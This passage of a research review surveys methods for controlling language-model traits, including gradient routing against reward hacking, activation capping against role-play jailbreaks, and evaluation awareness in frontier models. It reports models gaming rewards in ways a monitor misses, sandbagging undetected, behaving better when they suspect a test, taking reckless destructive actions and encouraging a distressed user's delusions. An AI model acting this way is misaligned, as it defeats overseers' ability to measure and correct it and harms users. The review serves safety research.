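| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Preference training | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| RepBend, an earlier internal method | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
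| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC didn't always block the most attacks, but it avoided the excessive refusals that made some of the alternatives nearly useless. Part of this advantage may come from the term that keeps ordinary answers unchanged, which plain fine-tuning lacked. HARC was least effective against requests disguised as code because there was little harmfulness signal to build on. In Llama, the success rate of these attacks fell only from 35 to 29 per cent. Someone with access to the weights can also easily remove the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

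### Confining a behaviour to removable weights

Developers can try to decide before training where a model will store a trait, rather than searching for it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed masking the training updates so that selected examples change only a chosen part of the network, which developers can later delete. The first results for language models were mixed. When *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applied a similar method to repeated text, the model became worse in general, and removing the chosen neurons damaged it further. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses a less disruptive mask and trains the model to work with the removable weights set to zero. Both 2025 papers deal with what a model knows or has memorised rather than its traits.

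Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the intended task. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. Add two sets of new neurons to every MLP block, one to keep and one to discard.
2. Let the model attempt the task with both sets active, while a monitor flags the cheating it can recognise.
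3. Use flagged attempts to update only the discard set, and all other attempts to update both sets.
4. Also train the model with only the keep set active, usually on similar tasks where cheating is impossible.
5. Delete the discard set after training.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return a program that checked its solution. The monitor could detect cheating only when the checking program always passed. When Ward and colleagues penalised such programs, the model learned another way to cheat, which the monitor didn't detect, and used it on about 26 per cent of attempts. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after deletion, and performance on honest puzzles was about 16 points better than before training. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

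Deleting half of the new neurons doesn't fully explain GRAFT's success, because without routing the model still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts after the deletion. GRAFT probably worked partly because the model could keep cheating in the way the monitor could detect, so it gained little from finding other ways to cheat. But some of the skills needed for honest work may also end up in the deleted neurons, and GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than training with a reward penalty.

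In a larger test, Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on coding attempts, half of which cheated, and only a fifth of the cheating attempts were labelled. When instructed to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent. Without that instruction, most methods had low rates of cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

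Reward hacking is a behaviour and not just knowledge, so these experiments bring gradient routing closer to controlling traits. But none tried to confine sycophancy, malice or any other character trait. Such traits may be harder to route because the method needs some examples that clearly show them. In OLMo's preference data, where almost no answers looked sycophantic, a monitor would have had very few examples to send to the discard set.

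## Does control over traits make a model aligned?

Control over traits can make a model less harmful in the situations that researchers test. Alignment also requires good behaviour in untested situations, including those where bad behaviour would go unnoticed, and the evidence that control over traits produces this is much weaker. Steering sometimes changes how a model explains its choices more than it changes the choices, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently elsewhere.

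### The Assistant Axis

Preventative steering, penalties and gradient routing all act during training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried instead to keep a finished model in character while it talks to users. They looked for a direction that separates the helpful Assistant from the other characters a model can play, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure was as follows:

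1. List 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and write five instructions for each.
2. Have the model answer 240 questions under each instruction, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Collect another 1,200 answers from the model in its ordinary character.
3. Have a judge model mark whether each answer takes on the role fully, partly or not at all, and discard the last group.
4. Average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
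5. Subtract the average of the fully acted roles from the average of the ordinary answers.

The result is a difference of means, like a persona vector. Subtracting means always gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the main axis along which the roles differ. In all three models, it ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The ordinary Assistant lay almost at the end of this axis. At each model's middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with the difference of means. Similarity to the Assistant therefore seems to be a major way these models distinguish characters.

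Steering along the axis also had the expected effects. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger, it still introduced itself as a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and tracked the target model's position on the axis. The model stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed it about its consciousness. In one such conversation, Qwen assured a user that they were not losing touch with reality, though the user's relatives were worried. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave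 the world behind.

The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The message explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Practical questions could bring the model back. After Qwen had played an insider-trading broker for several turns, a few requests for explanations returned it to the normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

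Fifteen turns may be too few to show what happens in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in long agentic coding sessions, using a judge model and a check on whether the model broke a simple formatting rule. It found drift in these sessions too, so coding may not keep a model in character indefinitely.

Leaving the Assistant character isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The models' position on the Assistant axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The angel and demon roles put models about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. A monitor that used only this axis would often flag harmless role-play.

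### Keeping activations within a range

To stop a model from leaving the Assistant's normal range, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. It changes an activation only when its reading on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here v is a vector of length 1 along the axis. Suppose τ is 4. An activation with a reading of 6 stays as it is, because the smaller of 6 − 4 and 0 is 0. If the reading is 1, the formula adds 3v, which raises the reading to 4. Ordinary steering would shift both activations by the same amount.

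The threshold was close to the Assistant's own average reading. The best settings applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network. Capping with these settings reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four benchmarks (instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence) hardly fell, and some rose slightly.

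This is a good result for a method that needs no retraining, but many attacks still worked. The jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time in the three original models, so a 60 per cent reduction would leave 26 to 35 per cent. Lu and colleagues also used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so that combination probably looks somewhat better than it is.

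They then replayed the worrying conversations with capping on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama responded to signs of distress by suggesting that the user talk to other people. The replays reused the original users' messages, but a real user would probably have responded differently to the calmer replies.

Capping also holds the model to whatever Assistant character training has produced, even one that flatters users or gives dangerous advice. Lu and colleagues therefore treat building a good persona and stabilising it as separate problems.

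### What developers report about frontier models

Anthropic has published the most detailed of these accounts of frontier models' internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features included ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes a system that regularly sampled training transcripts and searched them for features linked to deception, reward hacking, and awareness of being tested.

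Behavioural tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects a test. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another unofficial summary, quotes Anthropic's finding in the card that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main test suite. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 29 per cent of the time, the suite will measure a rate of 7.1 per cent. The error would be larger if the model were more often suspicious in the scenarios most likely to bring out bad behaviour.

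Anthropic has also used steering to study this problem in Claude Opus 4.6. It suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, then ran the steered model through automated audits and tests of deception, sycophancy, agentic misalignment and biology knowledge. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the steered model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, while other results changed little.

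Anthropic offers two explanations. The original tests may have made the model look safer than it would be in use, or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would show the same caution with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations become active during real attempts at misuse.

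Mowshowitz also reports that steering reduced the model's written remarks about being tested but had less effect on its unstated awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead steered open Olmo and Qwen models towards evaluation awareness, which made them mention it more, to a degree that varied by model. The study also found that the internal representation and the written remarks don't necessarily go together. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

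Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that what it is doing is transgressive. If so, teaching it to recognise wrongdoing more accurately might not stop these actions. Small agents similarly asked needless questions even when their activations indicated that the request was clear.

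OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses behavioural tests to support its main claim about alignment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. If the flagging system relied on this reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be due to Astra revealing less.

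When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting.

OpenAI also uses probes in its capability tests, according to the card as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside commentary. The probes identify refusals, which OpenAI counts as successes. If a model solves 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and refuses 20, for example, the estimate is 60. This gives a cautious upper limit on what the model could do, but the commentary suggests that some apparent jumps in Astra's abilities come from counting refusals this way. A trait probe can therefore affect a safety assessment even when nobody uses it to control the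 model.

Google DeepMind's approach starts from dangerous capabilities. The framework behind its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. It has no obvious counterpart to Anthropic's 29 per cent figure.

Outsiders have examined some of these claims, but from the published documents and not from the models:

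- *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* praises that card's openness but argues that it underestimates evaluation awareness. It also notes that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so they may share the same mistaken assumptions.
- *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* reviews documents from four developers. It warns that when a card doesn't connect its measurements to its safety claims, readers can only partly trace how the developer reached its judgement.
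- The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the features for concealment and manipulation, but these are Anthropic's own findings and not a second measurement.

Outsiders would need access to a model's activations to check a probe or a feature independently. Conclusions such as the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", therefore remain the developer's own.

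### Words and choices in strategic games

Most trait scores come from a judge model that reads text, so they can't show whether steering also changes what a model decides. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) extracted an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5-7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, added it at layer 20, and had the model play six games with another agent. They recorded the model's decisions and had a judge model rate how altruistic each answer was.

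Steering affected the model's decision as well as its wording in a game where it received $100 and chose how much to give to a player who had no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with a steering coefficient of 3. In its explanations, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer when Sun and Zhang steered away from altruism and almost never when they steered towards it.

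The model's altruism rating and its offers didn't always change by the same amount. In another game, the model had cost the other player $100 and could offer compensation. At a coefficient of 5, its altruism rating was three times as high as without steering, but its offers were only 50% higher. Steering away from altruism was also unreliable. Small negative coefficients made the model slightly more selfish, but beyond −2 it offered more in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. If other traits behave the same way, a developer can't assume that subtracting a bad trait's vector will produce the corresponding good behaviour.

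When the model was steered with a forgiveness vector, the judge rated its answers as more forgiving in every game, but its decisions became less forgiving in several of them. In one of those, the model could send money to an agent that had betrayed it. The other agent received triple the amount and decided how much to return. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the other agent and focus on the possible gains, but under strong steering it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of about $30.

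The forgiveness may still have been sincere. Sun and Zhang defined the trait as giving second chances and restoring trust, and a small first payment could fit that description. The unsteered model may also have sent more because it hoped for a profit, so the amount doesn't measure forgiveness alone. But someone who read only the ratings would have been wrong about how the agent would spend money.

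Sun and Zhang also extracted a separate vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be. This vector changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the original altruism vector did. An operator who made an agent more cooperative might therefore leave its expectations of others largely unchanged, and in many games the best move depends on those expectations.

The study covers one small model playing games for imaginary money. The same judge model both rated the answers and extracted the decisions. A change in disposition should appear consistently in choices, explanations and new situations. The altruism results partly meet that standard, but the forgiveness results don't.

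Better behavioural tests alone may not show whether a model is aligned. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tried to measure how two open models' dispositions changed after fine-tuning. When Qwen reasoned before answering, 93 to 98 per cent of its answers to questions about self-interest were aligned at the start, which left almost no room to detect an improvement. The study also didn't test changes that a model hides on purpose, which matter most for deceptive alignment.

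### Models that detect steering

Auditors who steer a model usually assume that it can't tell it is being steered. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested this assumption by training seven open models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. Training used 500 concepts, and testing used 121 others.

In theory, how easily a model can detect a vector v added with coefficient α depends on

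α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ describes how much activations normally vary. Suppose their variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. For the vector (2, 0), the formula gives α, and for (0, 2) it gives 2α. A push of the same length is twice as easy to detect along the second axis, where activations normally vary less.

The table shows detection on new concepts for five of the models. It also shows how often a separate steering vector made each model give a chosen wrong answer to a factual question, averaged over six steering strengths.

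| Model | Steering detected, before training | Steering detected, after training | Wrong answer produced, before training | Wrong answer produced, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

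No trained model reported steering when there was none. But detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it, and all five were easier to steer after training. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and incoherent output doesn't count as the chosen wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer more often.

The training itself also damaged the models. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, and the larger Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1 to 23 per cent without any steering. The greater susceptibility may therefore come from fine-tuning in general. Training copies of the models for as long on an unrelated task would help separate the two effects.

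These results don't mean existing audits are invalid. The models rarely detected steering before training, and afterwards they detected only vectors that pointed in roughly the same directions as those they were trained on. Gemma detected 89 per cent of the vectors made by the usual method but only 1 per cent of those made with principal component analysis. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also injected concepts such as London at a single token, whereas persona vectors are added throughout an answer.

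Still, a model that could detect steering might learn to change its answers in response. An auditor who steered such a model and found no bad behaviour couldn't be sure the vector had revealed its usual dispositions. The trained models showed no such strategy, but the researchers had trained them to report steering and not to respond to it.

### What trait control is worth

Activation capping is some of the best evidence that trait control is a practical safety tool. It made models respond more safely to distressed users with little measured downside, and it doesn't require anyone to know a model's goals. It may work only on failures that show up along a known direction, so a model with a hidden aim might stay within the permitted range by continuing to sound like a helpful assistant. But a model can harm a distressed user without having a hidden aim, so capping can be worth using even if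 it doesn't protect against deception.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability research actionable if its findings lead people to take useful actions outside the field that they wouldn't otherwise take. They judge a study by how precisely it describes the action and how well it tests the benefits. A method for changing a model's behaviour should outperform ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning, work in new settings and leave unrelated behaviour alone.

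Lu and colleagues meet part of this standard, because they describe a precise action and test it on two models. But the reduction of nearly 60 per cent is relative to the same models without capping. A developer would also want to know whether a better prompt or a little fine-tuning could do as well, since AxBench found that both often beat steering. OpenAI's refusal probes meet a different part of the standard, because they change a number the company uses to assess dangerous capabilities.

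David Bau objects that nobody can predict which discoveries will become useful, so researchers should be free to follow their curiosity. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value, and they want usefulness to be one measure among several. A harder problem is that an intervention can work even when its explanation is wrong, as when edits to random attention heads made a model truthful. Orgad and colleagues' criteria partly address this because they also cover whether the named components cause the behaviour, but a developer under commercial pressure may care only that the intervention works.

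A third position holds that controlling a model's behaviour gives little assurance that it is aligned without knowledge of its goals. Orgad and colleagues support a version of this, arguing that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, so nobody can fully establish it without interpretability. The forgiveness experiment supports this position, since better ratings came with less forgiving decisions. So does the finding that Opus 4.6 was more willing to assist misuse once Anthropic had suppressed its awareness of being tested.

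The best argument for using trait control now is that interpretability can't yet reveal a model's goals. A vector that controls deception, for example, doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers largely don't know how to verify that a dangerous mechanism is absent, even in models with published weights. Developers who waited to use trait control until they could read a model's goals would give up a partial protection without getting a better one.

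Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the claim a developer wants to make. Capping experiments can support the claim that a model will give fewer harmful answers in conversations like those tested. To claim that the model would still behave well with a strong incentive to misbehave and no reason to expect detection, a developer needs evidence from inside the model that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Anthropic's steered audits are an attempt to get such evidence, but the two explanations for their results show how hard it is to interpret.

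### From open models to frontier ones

Researchers have tested some of these methods on frontier models, but they have rarely repeated the same experiments there. Anthropic has steered Opus 4.6 to reduce evaluation awareness and monitored Mythos Preview with SAE features, and OpenAI had earlier found persona features in GPT-4o. By contrast, researchers tested activation capping on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and ran the strategic games on one with 7 billion. Lu and colleagues say that none of their three models is a frontier model. All three are dense transformers, and only Qwen has the reasoning training that is now common, but the researchers switched off its reasoning mode.

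The main obstacle, according to Orgad and colleagues, is that the models that raise the greatest safety concerns are often proprietary. Their developers can therefore run the experiments, but other researchers can't repeat them.

Size could change the results in either direction. Larger models in the same family learned to detect steering more reliably. The detection rate rose from 85.5 to 95.5 per cent between the two Qwen 2.5 models, and from 43.3 to 86.9 per cent between the two Llama 3 models. But Fonseca Rivera and Africa report that, without special training, even production Claude models detected injected vectors unreliably when Lindsey tested them in 2025. Those models are older than Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the result may not apply to the models that developers now audit by steering.
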